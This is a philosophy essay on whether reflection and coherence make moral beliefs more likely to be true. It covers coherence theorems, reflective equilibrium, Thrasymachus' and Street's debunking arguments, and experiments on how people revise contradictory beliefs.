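Even if moral judgements have some starting credibility, we can't settle a disagreement such as Helen's and Paul's just by asking whose beliefs are more coherent. Two results show this, one published by Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann in 2003 and the other by Olsson in 2005. Both assume that the witnesses are independent and individually credible, which are the best conditions a defender of coherence could ask for.

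Olsson's proof concerns two witnesses who make the same report. We can illustrate it by comparing two investigations, one with two equally likely suspects and the other with ten. In each, both witnesses name the same person. A reliable witness always names the culprit, and an unreliable one picks a suspect at random.

| Chance that each witness is reliable | Named suspect is guilty: two suspects | Named suspect is guilty: ten suspects |
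|---|---|---|
| 20% | 69% | 58% |
| 50% | 90% | 93% |

Some measures of coherence give agreement about ten suspects a higher score than agreement about two, because it is more striking. But if the witnesses are only 20% likely to be reliable, agreement about ten suspects is less likely to be correct than agreement about two. A measure that gave the higher score to agreement about two suspects would go wrong when the witnesses are 50% likely to be reliable. A measure can avoid both mistakes only by giving the two agreements the same score. Olsson proved more generally that no measure can distinguish between cases like these and also guarantee that, other things being equal, the more coherent set is more likely to be true.

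In Olsson's proof, the probability that the report is true before anyone testifies can differ between the two cases, but Bovens and Hartmann hold it fixed. They found pairs of sets of three statements in which one set is more probable when the witnesses are less reliable and the other is more probable when they are more reliable. So whichever set a measure ranks as more coherent, the other is more likely to be true at some level of reliability.

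Huemer objects to these results too. He disputes the definition of independence and questions the assumption that a set's coherence depends only on how probable its statements are, separately and together. Other critics want to hold more things equal when comparing two sets. Olsson warns that if we hold enough things equal, coherence will lead to truth by definition.

Neither theorem implies that agreement is worthless. In the example, agreement raised the named suspect's probability of guilt every time. Computer simulations by Staffan Angere also suggest that, on almost all the established measures of coherence, the more coherent set is usually the more probable one. But exceptions are possible even when all other conditions are favourable. Even if Helen could prove that her moral beliefs were more coherent than Paul's, it wouldn't follow that hers were more likely to be true. We would need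 to know how reliable their judgements had been to begin with.

### Where could the starting credibility come from?

The witness model gives us a more precise version of the truth presupposition. Helen needs her moral judgements to do better than chance and their errors not to come from one source, but she does not have to know that any particular moral belief is true. Beisbart and Brun left open how much independent credibility is enough, and the answer depends on how many independent judgements a person has. With rates of 0.6 and 0.4, eight are enough to raise a claim's probability from 50% to 95%. With rates of 0.51 and 0.49 it takes 74, which is more than most people have about anything.

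Catherine Elgin accepts that coherence needs outside support. In her view, the commitments we bring to an inquiry can be "initially tenable", which means we need a reason to give them up. Without this requirement, she thinks, people could achieve coherence by ignoring whatever didn't fit. But she regards understanding as the main aim of inquiry and gives truth only a limited role. A realist who borrows her account therefore has to add that initially tenable moral commitments tend to be true.

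Beisbart and Brun try to supply something close to this in reply to Brandt. They require only some of the *final* judgements to have independent credibility, so it doesn't matter if many of the starting ones lack it, and background theories can help us discard those. They also think it plausible that people's sense of which judgements are credible is reasonably accurate, and say that everyone except a sceptic about justification has to assume this.

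This is persuasive for memory, since we can often check what we remember against photographs or other people's records. Any similar check on a moral judgement would rely on further moral judgements. We might appeal to a background theory on which moral intuition is fairly reliable, but Beisbart and Brun hold that such theories get their justification from reflective equilibrium. We could then ask Brandt's question about the judgements that support the theory.

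Some defenders of the method start from the more general principle that if something seems true to you, that gives you some justification for believing it, unless you have a reason to doubt it. This modest form of intuitionism doesn't treat any moral belief as certain, and it allows later reflection to overturn how things first seemed. It also treats ethics like other subjects, since we ordinarily believe there is a table in the room because there seems to be one. Mark van Roojen adds that intuitions need not be very reliable, because a process that checks somewhat reliable intuitions against one another can be more reliable than the intuitions themselves.

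The table of witnesses supports van Roojen's claim, provided the intuitions do better than chance. But being justified by how things seem doesn't guarantee that they do, since random killing seems required to Anna. Hayward (2017), in *Non-Naturalist Moral Realism and the Limits of Rational Reflection*, gives the example of a medieval samurai whose code puts honour above altruism. Because of this code, the judgements he finds most plausible are no more likely to be true than his other moral beliefs, and may be less likely. If he reasoned only from what seemed most obvious, he might reject the altruistic beliefs he shares with us.

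Ralph Wedgwood argues that nobody could possess moral concepts unless some of their moral intuitions were reliable, and that reflective equilibrium then removes the errors. His argument resembles Davidson's argument that interpreters must find most of a speaker's beliefs true, and it has a similar limit. A person might meet the requirement through judgements that nobody disputes, such as that pain is bad, and still do no better than chance on the questions that divide Helen and Paul.

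Against the critics, T. M. Scanlon argues that reflective equilibrium is the only defensible method, and Michael DePaul calls it "the only rational game in town for the moral theorist". Anyone who tells us to distrust a class of moral judgements has to make a moral judgement too, namely that whatever causes them is morally irrelevant. Even if we started from self-evident axioms, as Singer wanted, we would still have to decide which axioms seem self-evident. Kauppinen and Hirvelä add that abstract principles can lead to abhorrent conclusions at least as easily as judgements about cases can.

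Some philosophers think there is an alternative. Brandt proposed to test our desires by exposing them repeatedly to facts and logic, and some followers of Kant try to derive moral principles from what it takes to be a rational agent. But if Scanlon and DePaul are right, Brandt cannot recommend another method over reflective equilibrium on the ground that it avoids relying on judgement. His doubt about whether our judgements are credible would remain, but it would apply to every method.

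Reflecting on our moral beliefs will help if our judgements do better than chance, but it can also do harm. In the third case in the table, where the rates are reversed, reflection makes people more confident of what is false. Someone in that position would do better to leave her moral beliefs unexamined, although she would have no way of finding this out from her own judgements. So even if nothing will help when our judgements do no better than chance, it doesn't follow that we lose nothing by reflecting.

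### Does moral truth have to be coherent?

Hayward, by contrast, allows that some of our starting moral beliefs are true and others false, but argues that non-naturalist realists still have no reason to expect reflection to improve them. These realists think that moral facts are independent of us, are not the kind of facts that science studies, and cause nothing. Hayward asks how each kind of reflection could separate the true beliefs from the false ones.

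Judging one value by another may not tell us which to give up because, as Hayward points out, a true value can look bad when judged by another true value. Insisting on liberty looks unattractive to someone thinking only of equality, and favouring one's own children looks regrettable to someone thinking only of impartial justice. Neither reaction suggests that liberty or parental love is unimportant.

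Removing contradictions is safer, but Hayward thinks it seldom achieves much. Most of our moral beliefs are about reasons, and reasons, like the duties Williams discussed, can conflict without contradicting each other. We can have a reason to do as much good as possible and also a reason not to lie. Only a stronger belief, such as the belief that nothing ever counts in favour of lying, would produce a contradiction.

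Philosophers therefore usually look for something more than consistency, such as simplicity or freedom from conflict. Hayward sees no reason why moral facts that are independent of us should have these features. They might be complicated and full of conflict, with no deeper principle behind many of them. The claim that moral truth must be systematic is itself a belief about morality, and we need a reason to trust it more than the messy judgements we would revise to fit it. Simplicity has often been a good guide in science, but Hayward denies that this is evidence about ethics.

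This argument weakens Helen's position more than Paul's, since she gave up C largely to have a single simple principle. It has less bearing on the conflict among A, B and C. Those beliefs are jointly inconsistent, so at least one is false even if moral truth is as untidy as Hayward imagines.

The witness model doesn't assume that truth is simple, which may seem to answer Hayward, but we can apply it only after deciding which judgements concern the same claim. On this model, a claim becomes more probable when several independent judgements, each better than chance, support it. Helen's verdicts about a child in a pond and a child in a river count as two witnesses to a general duty of rescue only if the difference between ponds and rivers doesn't matter morally. If every case could have its own moral truth, each verdict would be the only witness to its own claim. Non-naturalists accept that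 two cases can't differ morally unless they differ in some other way. But actual cases always differ in some other way, so non-naturalists have to assume at least a little more order in morality than that. The assumption about ponds and rivers is very plausible, but it is itself a moral judgement, so it also needs a source of credibility.

Hayward agrees that we improve our moral views by making them more coherent. Coherent views help people decide quickly, explain themselves to others, and live with less guilt and anxiety. But he thinks these benefits are practical, and that if we revise our views for their sake, we are not looking for the truth as non-naturalists understand it. In his view, those who remain non-naturalists should accept that philosophers' carefully revised theories are no more likely to be true than views based on instinct or tradition.

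### What if reflection makes moral beliefs true?

Constructivists can avoid the problem by denying that moral truth is independent of reflection. On one version, which Sharon Street defended in 2006, torture is wrong for a person because the belief that it is wrong belongs to a coherent set built from that person's own values. Starting judgements don't have to be evidence of a separate moral fact, because moral truth is built from them. We therefore don't need to ask whether they do better than chance. Constructivists can also drop the truth presupposition, and they don't have to answer Hayward's question of why moral truth should be coherent.

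A contradiction still matters on this view, because A, B and C cannot all survive coherent reflection and so at least one is false. For Polemarchus, the definition of justice would be false if he would give it up after reflecting fully. His conversation with Socrates is some evidence that he would, though a few pages of questioning fall well short of full reflection. But if Reeve is right that Socrates was a realist, Socrates could not defend himself this way.

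This version has unwelcome consequences when people reach different equilibria. Helen's reflection leads her to reject C, and Paul's leads him to keep it. If each person's equilibrium fixes the truth for that person, then Helen may not buy the luxury and Paul may, and neither is mistaken. They thought they disagreed about what people owe to distant children, but each would be right about a different question. And if Anna reached a coherent equilibrium, she would be morally required to kill at random. Kauppinen and Hirvelä say that few philosophers accept this version, partly because of these consequences and partly because the wrongness of torture seems not to depend on anyone's beliefs.

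Kantian constructivists, among whom Hayward counts Rawls, tie moral truth to what every rational agent could accept. This would block Anna's conclusion, as long as some rational agents would reject it. But moral truth would then depend on a convergence that may not happen, and that seldom happened in Freivogel's simulations. If fully rational people remained divided about C, then on this view C would be neither true nor false, and neither Helen nor Paul would be right.

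A constructivist can get more agreement by building moral requirements into the procedure. Rawls did this by denying the people who choose the principles any knowledge they could use to favour themselves. Someone who accepts that this procedure is fair has a reason to accept the result. But Anna might not accept that it is fair, and we would then have to explain why the judgement that it is fair deserves more trust than hers.

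## What if the beliefs were instilled by rulers, upbringing or evolution?

If something unrelated to a belief's truth caused it, that is a reason to trust it less than the beliefs it conflicts with. Reeve raises this kind of doubt about Polemarchus' beliefs, and he takes it from Thrasymachus.

### Thrasymachus' argument

As Reeve's introduction to Plato presents it, the argument has five steps:

1. In every society the stronger party rules, and it controls education and upbringing by making and enforcing the laws.
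2. Rulers, like everyone else, pursue their own interests.
3. So they make laws and adopt conventions that serve themselves, including conventions about language.
4. These conventions largely determine what their subjects think justice and the other virtues are.
5. So subjects who try to be just serve their rulers' interests without realizing it.

Thrasymachus concludes that justice is really "the interest of the stronger". Socrates and Polemarchus think that justice is noble and makes the just person happy, but on this account they think so only because of their upbringing.

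Suppose Socrates objects that justice must be more than the rulers' interest, because it is a virtue and virtues benefit the people who have them. Thrasymachus can reply that this is what rulers want their subjects to believe. People would believe it whether or not it was true, so their believing it is no evidence against him. He can say the same about any other belief about justice Socrates might use. The fact that these beliefs support one another adds no evidence, just as agreement among witnesses adds none if they all heard the story from one person. Even a premise that seems true by definition may depend on a definition that suits the rulers.

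Reeve says that this undercuts the elenchus altogether, which goes slightly too far. Socrates can still look for contradictions among Thrasymachus' own claims, as he does in his first argument. Thrasymachus has said that justice is nothing but the rulers' advantage and that it is just to obey whatever laws the rulers make. He then admits that rulers sometimes make laws that harm themselves. These three claims cannot all be true, and none is a moral belief that Socrates has taken from Polemarchus.

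But this contradiction doesn't show which claim is false either. Cleitophon, who is listening, suggests changing the first claim, so that justice is whatever the rulers *believe* is to their advantage. Thrasymachus instead withdraws the third, saying that, strictly speaking, a ruler is not a ruler while making a mistake, just as a doctor is not acting as a doctor while making one. Rachel Barney, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Callicles and Thrasymachus*, finds this surprising because the claim he gives up seems obviously true.

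### Is the argument in the text?

Scholars disagree about Thrasymachus' basic position. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thrasymachus (fl. 427 B.C.E.)* lists some who think he gives the strong a natural right to rule and others who think he reduces justice to obeying existing laws. In his main explanation (338d–339a), Thrasymachus says that democracies make democratic laws and tyrannies make tyrannical ones. According to him, each government declares that what benefits itself is just for its subjects, and punishes anyone who disobeys. He doesn't mention education here, so Reeve has to infer that subjects come to believe what their rulers declare.

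Barney makes a similar inference. She thinks Thrasymachus is exposing justice rather than defining it. On her reading, he thinks that just behaviour benefits other people at the just person's expense, and that the powerful use talk of justice to control the weak. Just people, on this view, are dupes who have absorbed their government's propaganda.

Ackah (2025), in *'Justice is the Advantage of the Stronger'*, replies that nothing in the passage suggests a conspiracy of the strong against the weak. He reads Thrasymachus as describing how people take advantage of one another in societies that already have a moral code. Some of Thrasymachus' later examples fit this reading better than Reeve's. In a business partnership, an unjust man gets more than his just partner by profiting from an honesty he did not instil. He also pays less tax than a just man on the same property (343d).

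Klosko (1984), in *Thrasymachos' Eristikos*, draws a harsher conclusion from the same difficulty. Thrasymachus sometimes says that justice benefits the people who make the laws and sometimes that it benefits the people who break them, and these are often different people. Klosko thinks Plato deliberately gave him weak arguments because the scene depicts a debating contest, and that we should not expect a consistent theory from Thrasymachus.

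Thrasymachus also calls tyranny the most complete form of injustice, even while he praises it (344a). Long therefore thinks it is misleading to compare him to Karl Marx, as he explains in *Thrasymachus and the Relational Conception of Authority*. On a common reading of Marx, whatever serves the ruling class counts as just, whoever does it. Long suggests that Thrasymachus uses "the stronger" to mean someone stronger than the person acting. Subjects can then act justly by serving their ruler, but the ruler cannot act justly by serving himself. This is a problem for Reeve too, because rulers who designed the idea of justice to suit themselves would hardly have made it condemn tyrants. Reeve could answer that rulers need their subjects to admire self-restraint and cannot openly exempt themselves from it.

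Reeve defended his reading in a 2008 article, and Everson replies in *Thrasymachus on Justice, Rulers, and Laws in Republic I* (2020). Reeve thinks Thrasymachus has a single coherent theory, in which justice is whatever benefits a city's rulers and the city's laws determine what its people mean by "justice". Everson thinks Thrasymachus begins with the simpler view that being just means obeying the law, and changes his account of what a ruler is under pressure from Socrates. The dispute affects which beliefs Thrasymachus can discredit. If being just only means obeying the law, then subjects who think it is just to obey are right, however they came to think so. Their mistake is to think that being just is good for them.

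The argument that Reeve describes is serious whether or not Thrasymachus makes it. It requires only that a belief would have spread even if it were false, not that anyone conspired to spread it. For example, a belief might spread because it suits the people who run the schools and courts, even if they sincerely hold it.

### Does Thrasymachus exempt his own claims?

Barney points out that Thrasymachus assumes that people benefit from wealth, power and the pleasures these bring, and that one person can have more of these only if someone else has less. Socrates offers counterexamples to the second assumption. A doctor who cures a patient makes nobody else less healthy, and one musician can play in tune without putting another out of tune.

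Thrasymachus probably took these assumptions from common opinion, since Barney finds them in other speeches in Plato and in other writings of the time. If Socrates' upbringing discredits his beliefs about justice, Thrasymachus' upbringing might also discredit his beliefs about wealth and power. Thrasymachus could answer that rulers have no reason to make their subjects ambitious. But rulers need soldiers who will fight for pay, so they may have some reason to encourage a love of money.

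Thrasymachus can defend part of his position by separating his explanation from his advice. To explain why people admire justice, he need only say that their admiration gets rulers what they want. This claim about politics and psychology can be true even if what rulers want is worthless. But when he calls just people simpletons, he relies on his own beliefs about what is worth having, and he has given no reason to exempt those from suspicion. He also has to explain how he escaped the influence of his own education. If he escaped it, education does not fully control what people think, and others may also have moral beliefs that their rulers did not give them.

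### Plato's answer

According to Reeve, Plato's answer is to look for knowledge that rulers cannot distort. The philosopher-kings who govern the ideal city in the *Republic* study mathematics for years, and then dialectic, a kind of philosophical training descended from the elenchus. They eventually come to know the form of the good, or what goodness is in itself. This knowledge is based on mathematics and science, so it does not depend on what a society teaches about good and bad or just and unjust. Reeve concludes that it is immune to Thrasymachus' challenge.

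Mathematics understandably appealed to Plato, since a tyrant gains nothing by teaching false geometry and a student can check a proof without trusting the teacher. But it is not obvious that anyone can learn from mathematics whether to harm an enemy. The philosopher still has to move from truths about numbers and shapes to truths about what is good, and Thrasymachus could ask whether upbringing affects that step.

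The philosopher-kings also control their subjects' education, as Thrasymachus says all rulers do. Reeve explains that they design a system of upbringing to share the benefits of their knowledge with citizens who cannot acquire it themselves. Most citizens of the ideal city therefore get their moral beliefs from their rulers, yet these beliefs are supposed to be largely true. They differ from the beliefs Thrasymachus describes because the philosopher-kings know what is good and teach accordingly. But an ordinary citizen would find it hard to tell which kind of ruler he had, because either kind would have taught him that his rulers were wise.

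### Modern debunking arguments

Philosophers now call an argument like Thrasymachus' a "debunking argument". Its causal premise is that a certain process led someone to hold a belief. Its epistemic premise is that this process would have led to the belief whether or not it was true. If both premises are right and the person has no other grounds for the belief, the belief is unjustified. In Plato's city, the causal premise is true of most citizens, but the epistemic premise is false.

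A debunking argument can give us reason to doubt a belief without showing that it is false. Richard Joyce gives the example of a pill that makes people believe, correctly, that Napoleon lost the battle of Waterloo. If you discovered that you believed this only because someone had slipped you the pill, you should stop being sure of it until you had checked.

Sharon Street published the best-known modern version in 2006, with natural selection in place of Thrasymachus' rulers. Nearly everyone thinks, for example, that we have stronger reasons to care for our own children than for strangers' children. People who were inclined to think this way left more descendants, so we should expect to find the belief today whether or not it is true. Street argues that evolution has influenced our basic values so widely that moral realists face a dilemma.

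- They may say that evolution's influence had nothing to do with the moral truth. But then it would be a remarkable coincidence if our beliefs were mostly right. Street compares this to setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides decide where the boat goes.
- They may say that evolution favoured people who could recognize moral truths. But this is a scientific hypothesis, and Street thinks it is a poor one. We can explain why parents who valued their children left more descendants without supposing that they had recognized any moral truth.

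Realists might hope that reflection has since corrected the errors. Street replies that when we reflect, we test some of our values against others that evolution has also influenced. This is Reeve's objection with a different account of where the beliefs came from. Street uses the argument to support constructivism, not to attack morality.

### Replies to Street

In separate replies published in 2010, David Enoch and Erik Wielenberg defend realism by proposing a third factor that explains both the moral truth and our beliefs about it. Enoch suggests that survival is at least somewhat good. Evolution gave us values that promote survival, so those values tend to favour something that really is good. In Wielenberg's example, anyone who can believe that she has rights must have fairly advanced mental abilities, and these same abilities give her rights. On both accounts, our beliefs match the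 moral facts without being caused by them, and the match is not a coincidence.

Critics, including Street, object that these explanations assume a moral truth to defend our knowledge of moral truths. Enoch assumes that survival is good, and Wielenberg assumes that beings with certain abilities have rights. An admirer of Thrasymachus' rulers could similarly argue that public order is good, that rulers teach whatever preserves it, and that what they teach about justice is therefore roughly true. Most of us would reject that argument because we think there is more to justice than order. So how convincing these explanations are depends on their moral assumptions.

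Katia Vavova replied in 2014 that Street cannot avoid moral assumptions either. If we set aside every moral belief, including the belief that pain is bad, we cannot say whether evolution gave us a false belief about pain, because we have no idea what the moral truth might be. We would have no independent reason to think our moral beliefs reliable, but also no reason to think them mistaken. Vavova adds that if lacking an independent reason were enough to discredit our moral beliefs, it would discredit our senses too, since we cannot check our senses without using them.

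Vavova shows that debunking every moral belief at once is harder than it seems. But the comparison with the senses is imperfect. When biologists explain why our ancestors could see lions, they mention lions, because seeing one that wasn't there or missing one that was would have made our ancestors less likely to survive. If Street is right, biologists can explain our moral beliefs without mentioning any moral facts. Realists therefore still haven't explained why our moral beliefs are reliable in a way that would satisfy someone who doubted that they are.

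Even if Street's argument succeeds, it cannot help us decide which belief in an inconsistent set to give up, because it discredits them all equally. The replies don't help either, because they restore some credit to moral beliefs in general. Enoch's explanation would support both A and C in the drowning-child example, since saving nearby children and keeping resources for one's own family both promote survival. To decide between A, B and C, we need an argument that discredits some of them more than others.

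### How selective debunking could break a tie

The person who began with a credence of 0.8 in each of A, B and C lowered each to 0.59 when she noticed the contradiction, so she had no candidate for rejection. Suppose she now learns that one belief has a discreditable origin, and that she should have given it a credence of only 0.5 before considering the contradiction. The table shows her resulting credences if we again treat the three beliefs as independent and rule out the case in which all are true.

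| What she discredits | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| C only | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.26 |
| B only | 0.71 | 0.26 | 0.71 |
| A only | 0.26 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| All three | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.43 |

If she discredits only C, she has a reason to reject C and also becomes more confident of A and B, because C is now the most likely source of the contradiction. If she discredits all three, she has even less reason to believe any of them but still cannot choose between them. The contradiction then has little effect, because someone who starts with a credence of 0.5 in each of three beliefs already doubts them enough to satisfy the rule about degrees of disbelief.

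Singer's 2005 argument about the trolley cases is the most discussed selective argument. Most people approve of diverting the trolley but not of pushing someone off a footbridge to stop it. Joshua Greene and colleagues had found in 2001 that cases like the footbridge produce more activity in brain areas associated with emotion. According to Singer, we have inherited a strong emotional reaction to killing with bare hands because people could kill that way throughout our evolution, whereas diverting a trolley has been possible for only a century or two. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes him as seeing no moral importance in whether a way of killing was possible a million years ago, and he concludes that we should not give such reactions a central role in ethics.

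Selim Berker objected in 2009 that the brain scans add no real support to arguments like this. The arguments depend on the judgement that the difference between the two cases is morally irrelevant, which is itself a moral judgement. Someone who thinks it matters whether you use a person's body to stop the trolley will not accept that the difference is only one of evolutionary history. Singer can reply that he is entitled to rely on some moral judgements, since he is not trying to discredit all of them. But he then needs those judgements to be more trustworthy than the one about the footbridge.

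Discrediting the difference between two reactions also doesn't show which one to change. Singer would allow both killings, but we could equally forbid both. Judith Jarvis Thomson, who did much to make the trolley problem famous, came to think in 2008 that the bystander may not divert the trolley.

Some causes of moral judgements are more clearly irrelevant to their truth than the one Singer chose. The encyclopedia describes a 2015 study by Schwitzgebel and Cushman in which even professional philosophers' judgements changed with the order and wording of the cases. Nobody thinks that reading about an act second makes it wrong, so such evidence can discredit a judgement without a controversial moral premise. But it discredits only judgements that change in this way.

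### Should we trust abstract principles more?

In 2008, Michael Huemer proposed a more general ranking of moral intuitions by how far we should trust them. He thought that emotion, culture and biology are especially likely to distort intuitions about particular cases and everyday moral rules. He was also wary of broad theoretical principles, because people often accept them after thinking of only a few examples. He therefore put most trust in formal intuitions, which limit what an ethical theory can say without calling anything in particular good or bad. One example is that if A is better than B, and B is better than C, then A is better than C. It is hard to see how this belief would have served a ruler or helped anyone raise children.

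Huemer's suggestion resembles Plato's turn to mathematics and has a similar drawback. Formal principles are so abstract that they rarely settle a moral question unless combined with other beliefs. Some philosophers, such as Larry Temkin, also reject the principle about betterness because of its consequences for particular cases.

B is a substantive moral belief, although it resembles a formal principle, so Huemer's argument gives it no special protection. Huemer accepts that two cases cannot differ morally if they are identical in every other respect. But a child in front of you and a child far away differ in many respects, and B is the claim that none of these differences matters.

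### Where did A, B and C come from?

C, the belief that you may buy a luxury with money that would save a distant child, seems to have the worst origins. It is convenient for anyone who buys luxuries. Natural selection would probably have favoured people who felt free to keep what they had for themselves and their families. Thrasymachus could add that wealthy people influence law and education, and that they benefit when everyone believes owners may spend their money as they like. Helen gave up C partly for reasons like these.

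Paul can reply that if C were only a product of self-interest, people too poor to buy luxuries should be less inclined to accept it. If they accept it just as readily, that counts against the self-interest explanation. Helen might then say that the rich have taught them to believe C. But if she uses self-interest to explain why the rich believe C and indoctrination to explain why the poor do, she can account for almost any result, so the results give her little evidence that C has a bad origin. To get stronger evidence, she would have to say in advance what she expected to find.

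People are surest of A, the belief that you must save the child in the pond, but it is also open to suspicion. Our ancestors could always rescue a child in front of them but could not send money abroad. If this history discredits our reaction to the footbridge, it might also discredit our reaction to the pond. Singer could answer that only the difference between our reactions to near and distant children is suspect. But we could remove that difference by caring less about the child in the pond. Hardly anyone would, because nearly every moral theory supports A, so it doesn't rest on a strong feeling alone.

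B seems to have the best origins if we consider only evolution. In 2012 Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Singer argued that natural selection would not have favoured equal concern for strangers, so it cannot explain away our belief in impartiality. But B might have come from a religious upbringing or a culture that values equality. Callicles, Socrates' opponent in the *Gorgias*, would call it a trick of the weak. As Barney explains, he thinks that "the weak and the many" make the laws for their own advantage and use them to hold down superior people. Thrasymachus says instead that conventional justice serves the strong. He and Callicles cannot both be right about the same society, so we need historical evidence before we accept either account.

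On balance, these considerations count most against C. But they reduce our confidence in C only to the extent that it depended on convenience or upbringing. Paul's theory of fair shares has since given him another reason to accept C. He may have looked for that theory because he wanted to keep C, which is a reason to examine the theory more carefully but does not show that it is wrong.

### Using a belief's history in reflection

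Defenders of reflective equilibrium can accept much of this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports two ways of doing so, both of which Folke Tersman discussed in 2008. We could exclude a judgement from the process if its origins have distorted it, by not counting it as a considered judgement. Or we could admit it and then revise it using a background theory about where it came from.

The second way is better for someone deciding between A, B and C. If Helen excluded C at the start, she would have to decide that its origins discredit it before she had heard Paul's case. If she admitted it, she could weigh its history against the arguments for it. She would then have two further beliefs, that people accept C mainly because it is convenient and that convenience is a poor guide to moral truth. Paul could restore consistency by rejecting either, so the history would not force him to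 give up C. But he would find it hard to deny that convenience is a poor guide, so he would probably have to argue that people accept C for other reasons. Psychologists and historians may have evidence about that.

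## Which belief do people drop when they are shown a contradiction?

Helen, who gave up C, and Paul, who gave up B, are invented. Psychologists have run experiments on what real people do when their beliefs conflict. We can learn from these experiments which beliefs people tend to keep and how stable those beliefs were to begin with.

### Do people hold contradictory beliefs at the same time?

It is hard to show that a person holds contradictory beliefs at the same time, because someone who contradicts what she said earlier may have changed her mind. Sommer and Lombrozo, in *Do Whales Have Hair?* (2025), think they were the first to show it systematically. Their two preregistered studies were about general knowledge, so they bear on moral beliefs only indirectly.

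In the first study, 500 American adults each answered three linked questions. One set asked whether whales have hair, whether whales are mammals, and whether all mammals have hair. When the questions came in that order, 20.5% of people gave answers that could not all be true. In the reverse order, people had just thought about mammals when they reached the question about whales' hair, and only 8% contradicted themselves. Everyone then saw their three answers together and could say which ones they wanted to change. People who had contradicted themselves were much more likely to want a change. Of everyone who wanted one, 70% picked an answer that had helped to cause a contradiction.

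People can give inconsistent answers without having inconsistent beliefs, because they may understand a question differently once they have seen the next one. The second study, with 274 people, therefore added questions likely to cause this shift, such as whether all ducks lay eggs, whether male ducks lay eggs, and whether male ducks are ducks. On these questions 38% of people gave inconsistent answers, compared with 22% on questions like the one about whales. When Sommer and Lombrozo asked the inconsistent people what had gone wrong, only 8% blamed their own answers in the duck cases, compared with 42% in the whale cases. Most of the others blamed their reading of the question. About 8% of the whole sample met all three conditions of a strict count: they contradicted themselves, wanted to revise, and thought their own answer was at fault.

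Sommer and Lombrozo conclude that people correct contradictions only among beliefs they have in mind together. If moral beliefs work the same way, someone could believe A, B and C for years without correcting the contradiction, because she seldom thinks about drowning children while she is shopping.

Questions about whales have known answers, so we can compare consistency with truth. In the easier order, 92% of people avoided contradicting themselves by the study's count, but only 39% gave answers that were both consistent and correct. The others who avoided contradiction were consistently wrong or answered "I don't know" to at least one question. We can't tell whether people's revisions made their answers more accurate, because they said which answer they would change but not what they would change it to. For example, someone who thinks that whales are mammals without hair could become consistent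 by wrongly deciding that some mammals have none.

### One case against one principle

Horne, Powell and Hummel (2015), in *A Single Counterexample Leads to Moral Belief Revision*, studied a conflict between a moral principle and a judgement about a case. The principle was that in matters of life and death you should always do whatever is necessary to save the most lives, and most people agree with it quite strongly. In the case, Transplant, someone could kill one patient and use his organs to save five others, which hardly anyone approves of. Since killing the patient would save the most lives, the principle and the judgement cannot both be true.

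In the first experiment, 195 people recruited online judged six short stories. The last story was Transplant for one group and a story with no moral content for a control group. Everyone then rated their agreement with the principle, along with several other statements, on an unnumbered slider. About six hours later, 67 of them returned and rated the principle again. Among these 67, the Transplant group agreed with it less than the control group did, by 0.79 standard deviations at first and 0.59 after the delay.

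A second experiment began with 373 people, and the analysis included the 117 who finished. A randomly chosen person from the control group had about an 80% chance of agreeing with the principle more strongly than a randomly chosen person who had read the case, both immediately and six hours later. Horne and colleagues also added two groups who rated the principle only after the delay, and for them the figure was 67%. Reading the case had therefore weakened people's belief in the principle even when they weren't asked about it at the time.

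The delay makes it less likely that people were just upset by the story or trying to look consistent. But six hours is not long. About two thirds of the participants also never came back, although their first ratings did not differ reliably from those of the people who did. Nobody rated the principle before reading the case, so we have to infer the change by comparing groups.

The design does not quite show that people give up principles and keep their judgements about cases. Everyone judged the case first, and Horne and colleagues did not ask about it again, so people may have become less sure of that judgement too. Horne and colleagues also mention that some people may have agreed with the principle without imagining that "whatever means necessary" included killing a patient. Like the people who said that all ducks lay eggs, they would have put their belief too broadly, and Transplant would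 have helped them see what they had meant.

Even if people always gave up the principle, this would not show that they were right to, any more than it did for Polemarchus. We would need a reason to think that the beliefs people keep are more often true than the ones they drop. Lerner and Leslie offer one in *Generics, Generalism, and Reflective Equilibrium* (2013). Psychologists have found that people often accept false universal statements, such as "all ducks lay eggs". Lerner and Leslie use this finding to argue against always favouring general principles when they conflict with judgements about cases. If we tend to say "all" when we should say "most", we have some reason to be suspicious of a moral principle that contains the word "always".

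This argument has the right form, because it relies on how often a kind of belief is false and not on how readily people drop it. But it applies only to principles that people accept in this careless way. B, the belief that no difference between a near child and a distant one matters, is universal too, but someone who has checked the differences one by one and found that none matters has more support for B than most people have for their belief about ducks.

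People often dismiss statistics that contradict their views on the death penalty, or even read them as support. Horne and colleagues suggest that their own participants changed their minds more easily because it is hard for people to dismiss their own reactions to Transplant. This may be the best practical argument for Socrates' insistence on sincere answers, though it explains only why his questions persuade people, not why the conclusions are true. Horne and colleagues expect that people with strong convictions, especially public ones, may deny that the principle applies to the case rather than change their minds.

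### Two verdicts side by side

*If You're Going to Do Wrong, at Least Do It Right* (Barak-Corren et al., 2018) sets two judgements about cases against each other. In Divert, you can send a runaway boxcar down a side track, where it will kill one worker instead of three. In Drop, you can open a trapdoor that drops a man in front of the boxcar, killing him but saving five others. You use a switch in both cases, so they don't differ in physical contact. Some people saw only one case. Others saw both happening at once and had time to use at most one switch.

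| Experiment | Would divert, seen alone | Would drop, seen alone | Both cases: drop | Both cases: divert | Both cases: do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, "What would you do?" | 75.5% | 41.0% | 45% | 18% | 37% |
| Second, "What would you do?" | 87.5% | 41.4% | 43% | 23% | 35% |
| Second, "What should you do?" | 73.0% | 38.4% | 46% | 19% | 36% |

The first experiment had 300 participants, and the two versions of the second had 201 and 309 after exclusions. Diverting is much more popular than dropping when people see each option alone, but it is the least popular option when they see the options together.

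The principle that you should save as many people as possible favours Drop, and the principle that you should never cause harm favours doing nothing. Only the intention principle, which forbids using someone's death as a means but allows causing it as a side effect, favours Divert. Barak-Corren and colleagues conclude that people who compare the cases reject the intention principle and move to one of the other two.

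The fall from 75.5% to 18% is larger than the actual change of mind. Many people who would divert the boxcar would also drop the man, and when they can do only one, they drop the man to save five people instead of three. If everyone who would drop the man would also divert the boxcar, then about 35% of people in the first experiment would divert but not drop, and only their verdicts differ between the cases. When both cases appeared together, 18% of people still chose to divert, so about half of this group kept to the intention principle. Most of the other half apparently moved to doing nothing. The same calculation gives about half in both versions of the second experiment. These estimates are rough because different people answered the separate and joint questions.

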